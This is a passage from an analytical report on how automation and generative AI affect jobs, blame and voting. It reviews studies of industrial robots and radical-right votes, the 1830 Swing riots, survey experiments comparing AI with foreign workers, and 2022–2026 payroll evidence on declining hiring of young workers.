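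Answers in these experiments are a poor guide to elections. Respondents in Japan would have given visas to about 66% of the migrants, yet in July 2025 Sanseito, a new party with an anti-immigrant campaign, won 14 of the 124 seats contested in the upper house. Respondents in England would have admitted about 62%, and a year later 38% of the British public called immigration the most important issue facing the country. Someone who thinks overall immigration is too high can still easily approve one qualified nurse or fruit picker. An experiment of this kind shows which migrants people prefer, but not how many they would accept or whether the issue would decide their vote.

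If people judge AI the way they judge migrants, they will object less when it does work that employers can't find anyone to do than when it answers phones at a clinic that already has four receptionists. This is the appeal of the Parti Québécois proposal to meet labor shortages with machines.

A worker's own exposure to AI is therefore likely to predict opposition mainly where the worker can name the competitor. The programmers in 2009 could point to a visa and often to a colleague who held it. A translator whose agency switches to a translation program can also name the competitor. An office administrator who reads that AI could do 40% of her tasks has no particular product or employer to oppose. To predict opposition by occupation, a forecaster would do better to list the jobs for which one recognizable product can do most of the work than to rank every job by its exposure. Wider opposition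 would depend on what people think AI is doing to their country, and it could include pensioners and others without jobs.

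## What robots did to votes, and who was blamed

Industrial robots are the closest past case of nonhuman competition for jobs. They weld, paint and pack, mostly in factories, and firms in rich countries have installed them in growing numbers since the early 1990s. When robots came to German factories, workers mostly kept their jobs but their pay suffered, and the factories hired fewer young people, according to Gallego and Kurer's 2022 review, *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*. Much the same happened when Czech commuters arrived in Bavaria.

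### Radical-right votes in Western Europe

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (*We Were the Robots*, 2019) studied 83 elections in 14 countries between the early 1990s and 2016. They used a shift-share design, which measures a region's exposure as the number of new robots per worker expected from its earlier mix of industries. Firms buy more robots in good times, when voters may also be more likely to support mainstream parties, so they predicted each country's robot adoption from the number of robots the same industries were adding in the other countries.

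Radical-right parties gained 1.8 percentage points more in regions where exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher, a typical gap between regions. The effect is large relative to these parties' average vote share of 5.7%, but it is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 3.4 points. Without the correction for good economic times, the estimate is about 0.8 points.

The number of robots looks too small to explain the effect on votes. One standard deviation is roughly 20 extra robots per 100,000 workers over the two years before an election. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that each extra robot in an American local labor market removes about six jobs. At that rate, 20 robots would remove 120 jobs, or 0.12% of the total, while 1.8% of votes moved. Most of the voters who switched can't have just lost a job to a robot. Regions that were adding robots quickly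 may have been doing so for years, so the estimate may include the effect of earlier job losses. People who still had jobs may also have been reacting to what they saw around them.

Some direct evidence suggests that people who kept their jobs reacted politically. A study by Thomas Kurer, described in *Does automation increase support for the far right?* (Jacobs, Tasin and Mannan, 2024), compared people in Germany, Switzerland and Britain who did routine work, which follows fixed rules and is easiest to automate. Those who kept their routine jobs were more likely to vote for the populist right. Those who lost or left them leaned toward left-wing parties but were 6 to 15% more likely not to vote at all. A forecaster who looks for backlash among the newly unemployed may therefore be looking at the wrong people.

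### Exposure person by person

Anelli and colleagues also tried to measure how exposed each individual was to robots. A person's current job can be misleading, because a car worker who lost his job to a robot and became a janitor in a fast-food restaurant would appear safe from robots. So the researchers used each person's age, sex, education and region to predict what job he or she would probably have had in the early 1990s. They scored those jobs by how easily machines could do them, and multiplied the result by how fast robots were spreading in the country.

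Among about 100,000 people in a European survey, those whose exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher were 2.8 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right. The difference was 1.3 points when exposure scores were based on workers' own views of how technology affects jobs instead of experts' views. More exposed people were also less satisfied with their government, less likely to have a permanent contract and less confident that they could influence politics. In the version published in 2021, people three quarters of the way up the exposure scale were 3.5 points more likely to vote for the radical right than people a quarter of the way up, according to Bocconi University, where all three researchers work.

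This measure has a weakness that the regional one lacks. Within one country and one election, people's exposure differs only by their combination of age, sex, education and region. A man who left school early and lives in an industrial region scores high, and men like him may vote for the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots. If robots had spread at the same speed everywhere, the calculation would still have found a link. Anelli and colleagues tried to address this by comparing people of the same occupational class with similar values and similar views on gay rights. The estimate fell by about a quarter.

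Voters exposed to robots moved away from pro-trade left-wing parties and liberal right-wing ones, and toward right-wing parties that favored protectionism. Left-wing parties that favored protectionism did not clearly gain, even though other studies find that workers at risk of automation want the government to do more about inequality. Anelli and colleagues suggest several reasons why the left didn't benefit. Voters had stopped believing promises of redistribution, the main left and right parties had become similar on welfare, and unions, which used to connect factory workers to the left, had shrunk. Radical-right parties offered a vague but broad promise to take back control, and some nationalist platforms included a tax on companies that adopt robots.

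Welfare spending may still affect how angry people become. Jacobs and colleagues cite research by Daphne Halikiopoulou and Tim Vlandas, who found that higher unemployment raised support for the far right in European countries with weak benefits and weak job protection, but didn't raise support for populists where both were strong. The political scientist Jane Gingrich expects compensation to help less with automation than it did with globalization, because workers may lose status as well as income.

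### The 2016 American election

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, asked whether robots had helped elect Donald Trump. They compared the change in each county's Republican share of the two-party vote from 2012 to 2016 with the growth in robots in the local labor market from 2011 to 2015. The Republican share rose 1.3 points more in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure to robots than in one at the 25th.

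Counties with many robots also tend to be more rural and less educated. When Frey and colleagues controlled for these traits, manufacturing, Chinese imports and differences between states, the gap fell from 1.3 points to about 0.4. It rose to about 0.9 when they predicted robot growth from the industries each area had in 1980. Another estimate, based on robots in European industries, has too wide a margin of error to be useful once all the other factors are included.

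They used the 0.9-point version to estimate the result if robots had hardly increased before the election. Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and with them the presidency, by 278 electoral votes to 260. That result is fragile, because she would have won Pennsylvania by only a hundredth of a percentage point. If the 0.4-point version is right, only Michigan would have switched, and Trump would still have won by 290 to 248. The study also assumes that Trump would have run the same campaign in a country with fewer robots.

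Frey and colleagues' work is stronger evidence that robots moved some votes than that they decided the election. It also leaves open why those votes went to Trump, since he barely mentioned technology. He talked about trade and immigration, and promised to bring back jobs in mines and factories, many of which machines had taken.

### Threshing machines, 1830

English farm laborers did attack machines in 1830. Many of them spent the winter threshing, which meant beating grain with a flail to free it from the husks, and this could bring in up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made a worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. In August 1830 laborers in Kent began to riot, and the unrest spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on officials. These became known as the Captain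 Swing riots, after the invented name on threatening letters. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The army put the riots down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) compiled a record of threshing machines for 9,674 parishes. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned the machines, mostly notices of farms for sale or to let, and added machines listed in farming surveys. About 26% of the parishes with a recorded machine had a riot, compared with 14% of the others.

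Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil type. Early machines could only thresh wheat at a profit, and wheat was harder to grow on heavy clay. Parishes on light soil therefore got more machines for a reason unrelated to how angry their laborers were. In 1830, unrest was much more common on light soil than on heavy soil, though it had been no more common there before.

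By this method, one extra machine caused about 6.5 riots, while a plain comparison of parishes gives fewer than 0.4. Much of the difference probably comes from incomplete records. Caprettini and Voth know of attacks on threshing machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements had mentioned a machine in only 36 of them, about one in nine. If the same was true elsewhere, there were about nine real machines for each one on record, and the estimate falls to about 0.7 riots per machine.

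Laborers were also less likely to riot over machines where they had other ways to make a living. The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town, where laborers could leave for a factory job, as in the other half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons, so that poor families could no longer keep a cow or a few sheep there. Caprettini and Voth treat these two results as suggestive, because the soil method doesn't work well on half of the parishes at a time. Unrest was also more common in more crowded parishes and those close to the first riot, whether or not they had machines.

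1830 is a poor match for robots for two reasons. Within about twenty years, threshing machines threatened the main winter work of the largest group of workers in most counties, and they created hardly any skilled jobs. Farm laborers also had no vote. Frey and colleagues ask whether Britain's Industrial Revolution could have happened if ordinary workers had been able to vote.

The laborers also knew what had taken their work, because the machine stood in the barn of a farmer they knew. Irish migrants were putting pressure on rural incomes in the same years, but Caprettini and Voth lacked the data to estimate how much this added to the unrest.

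An earlier 2017 version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that farmers in the riot areas adopted new technology more slowly for decades afterwards, and that patenting slowed there too. Caprettini and Voth don't repeat these findings in the published article, so they are weak evidence that riots can slow the adoption of machines.

### Blaming foreigners for what machines did

People who lose out to robots today rarely attack the robots. *Misattributed blame* means blaming one thing, such as migrants, for a loss caused by something else, such as machines. Wu (2021), in *Misattributed blame*, looked for this in a large national survey from the 2016 American election. Workers whose jobs machines could more easily take over were more likely to oppose free-trade agreements and to want limits on immigration, even after she allowed for the usual explanations of such views. Wu concludes that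 they were blaming foreigners for the effects of technology.

Wu has to infer blame from people's opinions, which requires knowing what really caused the job losses. She cites an estimate that new technology accounted for over 85% of the factory jobs America lost between 2000 and 2010, and trade for only 13%. The estimate attributes the rise in output per worker to technology. But output per worker also rises when imports close the least productive factories, so trade may have caused some of the losses attributed to technology. A machine operator who blamed Chinese imports in 2016 may have been partly right.

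According to Anelli and colleagues, the psychologists Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz found that people in the United States and Europe who worry more about automation also tend to be more opposed to immigration. They then ran an experiment that comes closer to showing cause and effect. Participants chose which workers a company should lay off, and they picked more immigrants when the company was cutting jobs because of labor-saving machines than when it was "restructuring".

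The participants knew that machines had caused the layoffs and still chose to put more of the burden on immigrants, so strictly speaking this isn't misattributed blame.

Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT, ran three experiments to test whether telling people about the jobs automation could take would change their minds. They went on opposing immigration and trade, even after seeing evidence that automation was by far the bigger risk to jobs, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). The information also didn't raise "support for policies that will prepare workers for future technological disruptions", Zhang wrote in a summary from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2019).

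These three sets of results mostly agree if the hostility comes from insecurity and not from mistaken beliefs about what caused that insecurity. Workers at risk feel insecure, and insecure people want fewer competitors of any kind. Correcting their beliefs about the cause would then change little, as Zhang found. Similarly, Alesina and colleagues found that telling people the true number of immigrants didn't change their support for redistribution.

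The layoff experiment suggests that thinking about automation makes people harsher toward immigrants, but Zhang's participants did not become more opposed to immigration. This may be because participants in the layoff experiment had to choose whom to lay off, so protecting one worker meant sacrificing another. Zhang asked about national policy, where people can worry about robots without having to choose between two workers.

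For a forecast, how people vote matters more than whether they blame the right cause. If people lose their jobs to AI and respond like the workers in these studies, much of the backlash will be votes against immigration. A forecaster who counts only anti-AI protests and bills would miss those votes, and a government probably wouldn't redirect them by explaining the real cause of the job losses.

### Why machines get off lightly

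Gallego and Kurer give three reasons why voters seldom blame technology. First, the change is complicated and hard to see. Second, most people in routine jobs in Britain kept doing routine work, and only 3.4% ended up unemployed, according to figures Jacobs and colleagues report. Third, routine work shrank mainly because fewer newcomers entered it, so few people saw a machine take their job.

Another reason is that a story in which one group takes from another is easier to believe than one about falling computer prices. The last is that politicians gain more from blaming foreigners, as the Swiss People's Party did over crowded trains. Wu adds that a tariff or a border wall sounds like a simple remedy, whereas few politicians want to argue that firms should be less efficient. Hillary Clinton was the only major presidential candidate in 2016 to acknowledge automation as a problem, and her campaign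 website mentioned it six times.

People also like technology. In a 2011 American survey, only 6.9% thought that more emphasis on developing it would be bad. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2021) found that most people saw new technology at work as good and few wanted to slow it down, though the minority who were worried did want governments to do so. Being worried, or having a job at risk, didn't make people much more likely to ask for compensation.

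People can see machines as a cause of job loss. Frey and colleagues cite a 2014 poll in which 35% of out-of-work Americans aged 25 to 54 gave jobs lost to technology as a reason they weren't working, slightly more than the 32% who said jobs had gone overseas. In a 2017 poll, 58% of Americans wanted limits on the number of jobs businesses can hand to machines. So there was an audience for a campaign against automation, but no major candidate tried to win it over. If one had, the studies of 2016 might have found much more blame for robots and less for foreigners.

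### The people who gained

Workers who gain from new technology also change how they vote. *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, by Gallego, Kurer and Schöll, used a British survey that interviews the same people repeatedly, and matched each person to the amount of computing equipment and software in their industry between 1997 and 2017. Workers with a middling or high level of education earned more as their industry went digital. They also became more likely to vote, to support the Conservatives and to support whichever party was in government. The researchers call them "ordinary winners" to distinguish them from the founders of technology companies. In an earlier version of the study, the people who lost out were more likely to support the UK Independence Party, which campaigned to leave the European Union.

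Gallego and Kurer argue that these winners outnumber the losers, so technology may cause less of an electoral backlash than many people expect. Suppose 60 of every 100 voters gain from a new technology and each becomes 1 percentage point more likely to support the government, while 20 lose and each becomes 3 percentage points less likely. The government gains 0.6 votes from the winners and loses 0.6 from the losers, so its total doesn't change even though a fifth of the electorate is noticeably angrier.

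The same thing can happen inside a region. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, found clear signs of economic distress and political discontent when they compared individuals, but these signs were hidden when they compared regions. So opposition can grow in a region where the average worker is doing well and the governing party is safe.

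Anelli and colleagues' 2019 study gives another reason to expect software to affect votes less than robots did. When they added investment in computers and communications technology to their comparison, they found no significant effect on votes, but the margin of error was wide enough that a moderate effect is still possible.

### From car factories to offices

All of this research is about robots and older software, and the data end in 2017 at the latest, about five years before ChatGPT made generative AI widely known. More than 70% of the robots in the statistics that researchers use are in the car industry, so Gallego and Kurer advise reading the robot studies as case studies of that industry. However, Anelli and colleagues' result holds when they leave out car workers.

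Robots therefore affected certain workers in certain places. Frey and colleagues conclude that robots mainly hurt men with few qualifications and benefited women with college degrees. Generative AI does office and professional work, so it affects many of the people who gained from robots.

AI is also spreading faster than robots did and is much less concentrated in particular regions. The number of robots in the United States rose only from about 1.3 to 1.7 per 1,000 workers between 2009 and 2015, mostly where factories already were. Eurofound's *Artificial intelligence and work* (2025) describes rapid experimentation with AI and rapid adoption in workplaces. Caprettini and Voth think that job losses are most likely to cause unrest when they are both fast and concentrated in one region, a combination that neither robots nor AI fits.

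The larger unknown is what the ordinary winners would do if they began to lose. In Britain, they steadied politics because digital technology kept raising their pay. If AI lowers it, governments could lose some of their most dependable voters just as new losers appear, and the two groups would no longer cancel each other out as they did in the example above. These voters may not move to the radical right. The losers from robots mostly had little education, as do many radical-right voters, whereas a translator or programmer with a degree may want a party that opposes AI without opposing immigrants.

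## Survey experiments that compare AI with foreign workers

In the United States, robots displaced the most workers in factory areas that imports and offshoring (moving production to another country, usually to save on wages) also threatened. This makes it hard to separate anger at machines from anger at foreigners in election results. Survey experiments can separate them by describing the same layoffs to everyone and changing only the cause.

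Most of these experiments compare machines with offshoring instead of with migrants. Moving a Spanish firm's work to a factory in China doesn't bring new neighbors or more crowded trains. The experiments therefore measure how people feel about foreign competition for jobs, but leave out much of what they dislike about immigration.

### Robots, Portuguese workers and Chinese workers

*Automation versus openness* (Kuo, Manzano and Gallego, 2023) reports a survey experiment run in late 2018 with 3,100 people of working age in Spain. Respondents read about an imaginary Spanish company that was about to dismiss almost all its workers and move production to another region of Spain, to Portugal or to China, where it would either hire new workers or have robots do all the work. Each respondent read one of these six versions, then said whether the government should compensate the dismissed workers,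 train them or prevent the move.

| Who takes over the work | Want the government to prevent the move |
|---|---|
| New workers in another region of Spain | 48% |
| New workers in Portugal | 55% |
| New workers in China | 57% |
| Robots, in any of the three places | about 49% |

The last figure follows from the other three and the average of 51% across all six versions. About 500 people read each version, so chance could produce a gap of up to 6 points between any two. The gap between foreign workers and robots is about 7 points, give or take 4, and is more reliable because it combines five versions.

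People objected to robots no more than they objected to Spaniards in another region. Moving production abroad can't explain the stronger opposition to foreign workers, because production also moved abroad in two of the three robot versions. People seem to have minded foreigners getting the jobs, and it hardly mattered whether the foreigners were Portuguese or Chinese.

Respondents were just as sympathetic to people who had lost work to machines as to people who had lost it to foreigners. Whatever the cause, about 57% wanted compensation for the dismissed workers and 79% wanted training for them. In a second experiment, Kuo and colleagues described pairs of unemployed people and asked which should have priority for a guaranteed income. Respondents were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose a person who had lost a job to technology than one who had lost it through low productivity.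 Offshoring, foreign competition and bad management had much the same effect as technology. Respondents distinguished between machines and foreigners only when asked whether the government should step in to stop the loss.

Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc (2025), in *The source of economic shocks matters for their political outcomes*, found a narrower gap in the United States. In December 2021 and January 2022 they asked 3,500 adults to imagine that a local company was laying off 1,000 people. One group read that the company was moving production abroad, another that new technology was replacing the workers, and a third that the company was going bankrupt. Everyone rated, from 0 to 10, how strongly they agreed that political leaders should prevent such layoffs. Compared with bankruptcy, technology raised the average rating by 0.85 points and offshoring by 1.42.

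By this measure, machines produced about 60% as much demand for political action as offshoring did, whereas in Spain they added almost nothing. Part of the difference probably comes from the comparison groups. Few people expect a government to stop a bankruptcy, but almost half of the Spanish respondents wanted the government to stop even a move within Spain.

Baccini and colleagues also asked what kind of leader would be best at preventing the layoffs. When the layoffs were due to offshoring, people gave slightly higher ratings to leaders who ignore the rules, accept that force is sometimes necessary, or help local people at the expense of others. The average rating rose by 0.23 points from about 5, which was only just statistically significant. Layoffs due to technology hardly changed the rating. The effects differed little by party, education or vote for Trump, so the stronger reaction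 to offshoring isn't confined to the voters most hostile to foreigners.

Both teams think machines provoke less anger partly because no foreigner benefits, and Kuo and colleagues add that people may think blocking robots would hurt the whole economy. Under either explanation, a voter can see AI as the greater threat to jobs and still want the government to deal with foreigners first. In an older survey described in Northeastern University's *Americans say AI poses greater job threat than immigration*, 58% of Americans chose AI as the greater threat to jobs over the next ten years, and 42% chose immigration and offshoring.

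### Jobs against prices

None of these scenarios involved generative AI. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, 2025) compared it directly with offshoring. In November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, the researchers surveyed 6,000 people in the United States and Canada. Each person saw four of 81 scenarios, either all about AI or all about offshoring, which combined different changes in jobs and prices. In one, AI halved the price of smartphones, eliminated 25% of factory jobs and created 25% more jobs in data science.

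People preferred AI to offshoring, and changes in prices affected their answers at least as much as changes in jobs did. Democrats favored AI most strongly. In an earlier summary of the results, Magistro and colleagues wrote that Democrats were generally optimistic about AI even when it displaced workers, while Republicans became more skeptical when it threatened jobs. Canadians were more divided than Democrats.

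Prices also mattered in a second experiment. Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, surveyed about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. Some read a news article about a firm whose new technology would eliminate jobs and lower wages. Others read that it would also create some jobs and might lower prices, and a third group saw tables with exact figures for each effect. People thought automation was fairer when they knew about the benefits. Vague descriptions of the benefits helped more than exact figures, perhaps because people imagined larger gains than the tables showed. Among those who saw the tables, a price cut of 20 or 50% did the most to make automation seem fair.

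The experiments may overstate the calming effect of lower prices because their scenarios present the job losses and the lower price together, which rarely happens in real life. Suppose an insurer replaces 200 claims clerks with software and passes on part of the saving, so that a $1,200 policy costs $1,188. Few customers will notice the $12, and fewer still will know where it came from, but the clerks and their families will know what happened. Firms with little competition may also keep most of the saving as profit.

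### Limits on immigration as a remedy for AI

In the 2023 survey, Magistro and her colleagues also asked people what governments should do about the changes they had read about. *The Coming AI Backlash*, their October 2025 article in *Foreign Affairs*, reposted on Eric Vandenbroeck's website, gives the average scores on a scale from 1 (strong opposition) to 5 (strong support). Retraining workers scored highest, at about 4, followed by regulation and then more social spending. Limits on immigration averaged 3.4 and limits on trade 3.2, so both leaned toward support.

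Among Republicans, limits on immigration averaged 4.0, higher than any other remedy for disruption by machines or offshoring, and limits on trade averaged 3.5, about the same as retraining. The article also says that respondents of every party ranked retraining first, which contradicts these scores.

This result doesn't show that AI made anyone more hostile to immigrants. Everyone in the survey read about either AI or offshoring, so we can't tell what Republicans would have said without reading anything. Many of them already wanted less immigration. The article also doesn't give separate scores for those who read about AI.

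The article also describes a study by Wu in which Republicans who heard that robots threaten jobs became markedly more hostile to immigrants, while Democrats became more opposed to trade. Zhang found no such change in experiments on automation, but an average over both parties may hide a shift within one of them.

The four-country experiment asked about skilled and unskilled immigration separately. Limits on skilled immigration were among the least popular of the eight policies, whichever version people had read. Language models compete mostly with office workers, so a voter who wanted to protect those workers by limiting immigration would limit skilled immigration first. The low support for this suggests that when people want to limit immigration in response to automation, they aren't considering who competes with whom.

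People's general beliefs about AI better predict which remedies they want. According to Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree*, substituters, who expect AI to replace workers, were more likely to favor immigration limits and taxes on firms that replace people with machines. The more hopeful complementers preferred retraining and social insurance. Substituters tended to be conservative and complementers liberal, so part of the difference in remedies may be the usual difference between the parties.

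The same researchers later sorted about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by their answers to questions about AI's effects on prices, quality and jobs, and found four sets of beliefs (Dolan, 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*). People who saw AI as a threat wanted policies that delay or prevent job losses, while optimists wanted policies that help workers adapt. The researchers think a political entrepreneur could easily exploit these divisions.

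### A politician's speech about AI

Few politicians had tried to exploit them by late 2024, when Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested what might happen if they did. They surveyed 11,418 people in Germany, Italy and the United States, and registered the study plan in advance, which makes it harder to search the data afterwards for a striking result. Some respondents read a short statement about automation and AI by a fictional politician, who promised to promote the new technology (the optimistic version), protect workers from it (the pessimistic version) or do both (the balanced version). A control group read nothing.

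Even without a statement, 64% thought politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The researchers also offered everyone a choice of three petitions matching the three statements. In the control group, 45% said they would sign one, with 17% choosing the pessimistic petition, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one. The table shows how each statement changed the answers.

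| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Would sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | no clear change |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |

The pessimistic statement also made people 12 points more likely to mention job losses when they explained their views, but no more willing to sign anything. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians have good reason to keep quiet about AI, because talking about it doesn't mobilize people and makes their opinions more moderate.

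Their evidence supports this conclusion only in part. The statements that made people less willing to sign a petition were the optimistic and balanced ones, and a party that opposed AI would use neither. A single text by an unnamed politician is also a poor approximation of a campaign. The Swiss People's Party repeated its complaint about crowding for years and blamed someone for it. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the same people again about two months later, the effects of the statements had disappeared. That suggests a party would have to keep talking about AI, but not that doing so would fail.

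The three statements generally moved people toward the balanced petition, but they widened the divide between optimists and pessimists among people over 65, people who were neither working nor studying, people who disliked technology, and people in jobs highly exposed to AI. The researchers compared many groups, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The result for people in exposed jobs would matter most for a forecast, since it suggests that people whose jobs AI could do respond differently to political messages about it.

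Political scientists have also used experiments to test how voters respond to candidates who promise to protect workers from technology. In *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?*, Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues (2024) begin by observing that parties fight less over technology than over other causes of economic change, though they have growing reasons to take it up. According to Battiston and colleagues, who cite this work, promises to protect workers won fewer votes in these experiments when the threat was automation or AI than when it was offshoring or immigration.

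### Telling people that AI will take jobs by 2026

Warnings about what AI will soon do change policy views even less than political statements do. In March 2024, Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Each of three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth group read no date.

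Participants who read any of the three dates predicted that automation would come somewhat sooner and worried slightly more about losing jobs to it. When the researchers analyzed each date separately, only 2060 raised worry significantly, perhaps because people found it easier to believe. Support for retraining, a basic income and limits on automation hardly changed. Campaigners therefore have little reason to expect an alarming forecast to win people over, though the experiment had only about 600 people per group and could have missed small effects.

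Seeing what AI can do may persuade people more than reading a date. In a 2025 experiment cited by Battiston and colleagues, Anelli and colleagues showed workers a video of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation. The video changed the workers' support for a tax on automation and for regulation of AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. Like the programmers who opposed H-1B visas, these workers could identify their competitor.

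### Losing more than a salary

Retraining and compensation are popular in most of these surveys, but they may not make up for everything a displaced worker loses. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. The study did not include an experiment, and Jacobs works at Google DeepMind, the AI company that supported it. He found that 26% of workers valued their job mainly for the pay, a third for its purpose or interest, 23% for the company of other people and 17% for the status. The shares were similar for rich and poor workers, and for office and manual workers.

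Jacobs also asked people how much guaranteed income they would need before they would give up their job. One in five wouldn't quit even for 120% of their salary. A government could therefore replace every lost salary and still leave many people feeling worse off. This may help explain why generous benefits haven't always stopped workers affected by technology from turning to populist parties.

Workers who valued their job mainly for the pay were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on politics, wanted the most redistribution, and were the most willing to tear down existing institutions. But in the other three groups, expecting AI to damage jobs in their own industry went with a larger rise in political pessimism and in the belief that the system is "rigged". As a hypothetical example, the first group's pessimism might go from 6 to 7 out of 10 once they expect such damage, while that of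 workers who love their work goes from 4 to 6.5. If AI displaces many people, much of the new discontent may therefore come from workers who are fairly content today.

Jacobs's survey can't show whether people's pessimism about AI came before or after their distrust of politics. Someone with a gloomy outlook may expect AI to ruin their industry and also think politics is rigged, without either belief causing the other. Some of the political questions were also asked only in Britain.

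### Imagined layoffs and real ones

Apart from the workers who watched the video, most participants in these experiments read about jobs in general or about somebody else's job at a fictional company. This is a reasonable way to study what voters want for their country, but we learn much less from it about what people do when they lose their own job or their child can't find one.

People also do less than they say they will. Battiston and colleagues gave everyone who had agreed to sign a petition a link to the real petition on Change.org. About 43% of the whole sample had agreed, but only about 3% signed, or one in fourteen of those who had said they would. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. Someone who read only the survey answers would overestimate both how many people would sign and how much support the optimistic petition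 would get.

The wording of a scenario probably also affects the comparison between machines and foreign workers. The Spanish respondents read about robots, which they may have pictured on a factory floor, and in every version the company left town. A clinic that replaces its receptionists with software stays in town, and patients can hear the change when they call. That could make AI's effects more noticeable than those of a robot in a distant factory, though patients would have no foreign rival to resent.

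The main comparisons between machines and foreign workers date from 2018, the winter of 2021–22 and late 2023, before many people had lost work to generative AI or thought they had. In April 2026, Baccini and colleagues still listed reactions to AI job losses as future research (McGill University, *Only some kinds of job losses cause voters to elect strong leaders*, 2026). Opinion has since moved. In September, Saad (2026) reported in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that the share of American workers who worry that technology could make their job obsolete had risen 7 points in a year to 27%. A month later, Brown and Rothschild (2026) noted in *Concern about finding a job is spiking* that fear of AI may already be hurting Americans' confidence, even if AI isn't yet taking their jobs.

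The division between the parties may even have reversed. In November 2023 Democrats supported AI most, and Republicans were quicker to turn against it when it cost jobs. By September 2026, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The questions differ, since the risks of AI include much besides unemployment. But a reversal is plausible, because President Trump has embraced AI since the 2023 survey and many voters take their party's side on an issue they haven't thought much about. A forecaster who relied on the 2023 answers would expect opposition to AI to grow mainly among Republicans, when it may now grow mainly among Democrats.

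## AI, jobs and elections so far, 2022 to 2026

Most participants in those experiments had to imagine losing work to a machine. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have gained nearly four years of real payroll data and one American presidential election to study. The job losses they have found are narrow and fall mostly on young people looking for work. Organized opposition to AI has so far mostly been about issues other than jobs.

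### Young people whom firms don't hire

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms until June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by AI exposure and compared how employment had changed in each since ChatGPT came out.

Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs in 2022, there are now 89. There would be 110 if their numbers had grown as fast as those of their peers in the other jobs, a gap of 19%. By the same calculation, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

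Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10%. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them were in the exposed occupations, so their missing jobs come to about 1% of all jobs in the sample. A loss of that size matters a great deal to people leaving college but would barely change national employment figures.

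Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer young people. The share of young workers leaving or losing their jobs fell at least as much in exposed jobs as in others. Lower hiring also caused most of the fall in local workers' employment in the Bavarian border towns. Pay fell there too, but AI has hardly affected pay so far.

The researchers also used records of what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate occupations where AI substitutes for workers from those where it complements them. Employment of the youngest workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, but did not fall in the same way where they mostly work through tasks with it. The link between handing over tasks and losing jobs weakened steadily with age, and workers over 40 gained where people used AI as a complement.

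*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, describes the gap without attributing it to AI and lists reasons for caution. The most serious is that education may explain part of the gap. Young workers' employment grew 18 points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference fell to about 9 points, with a margin of error of about 10. The market for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. A similar gap appears in jobs that don't require a degree, which fits the second explanation better.

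Exposed and unexposed occupations had begun to diverge before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains even without technology firms and computer occupations. AI is probably responsible for some of it, but nobody can yet say how much.

### France and Canada

French firms have also cut hiring, without any visible effect on total employment. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, October 2026), looks at permanent contracts, the secure form of employment in France. According to Le Monde Informatique's report on the study, *IA générative* (2026), permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell 28% between November 2022 and March 2026 in the most exposed occupations, such as translators, journalists and financial analysts, and 7.5%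 in the least exposed. In the exposed occupations, that means about 75,000 fewer hires a year.

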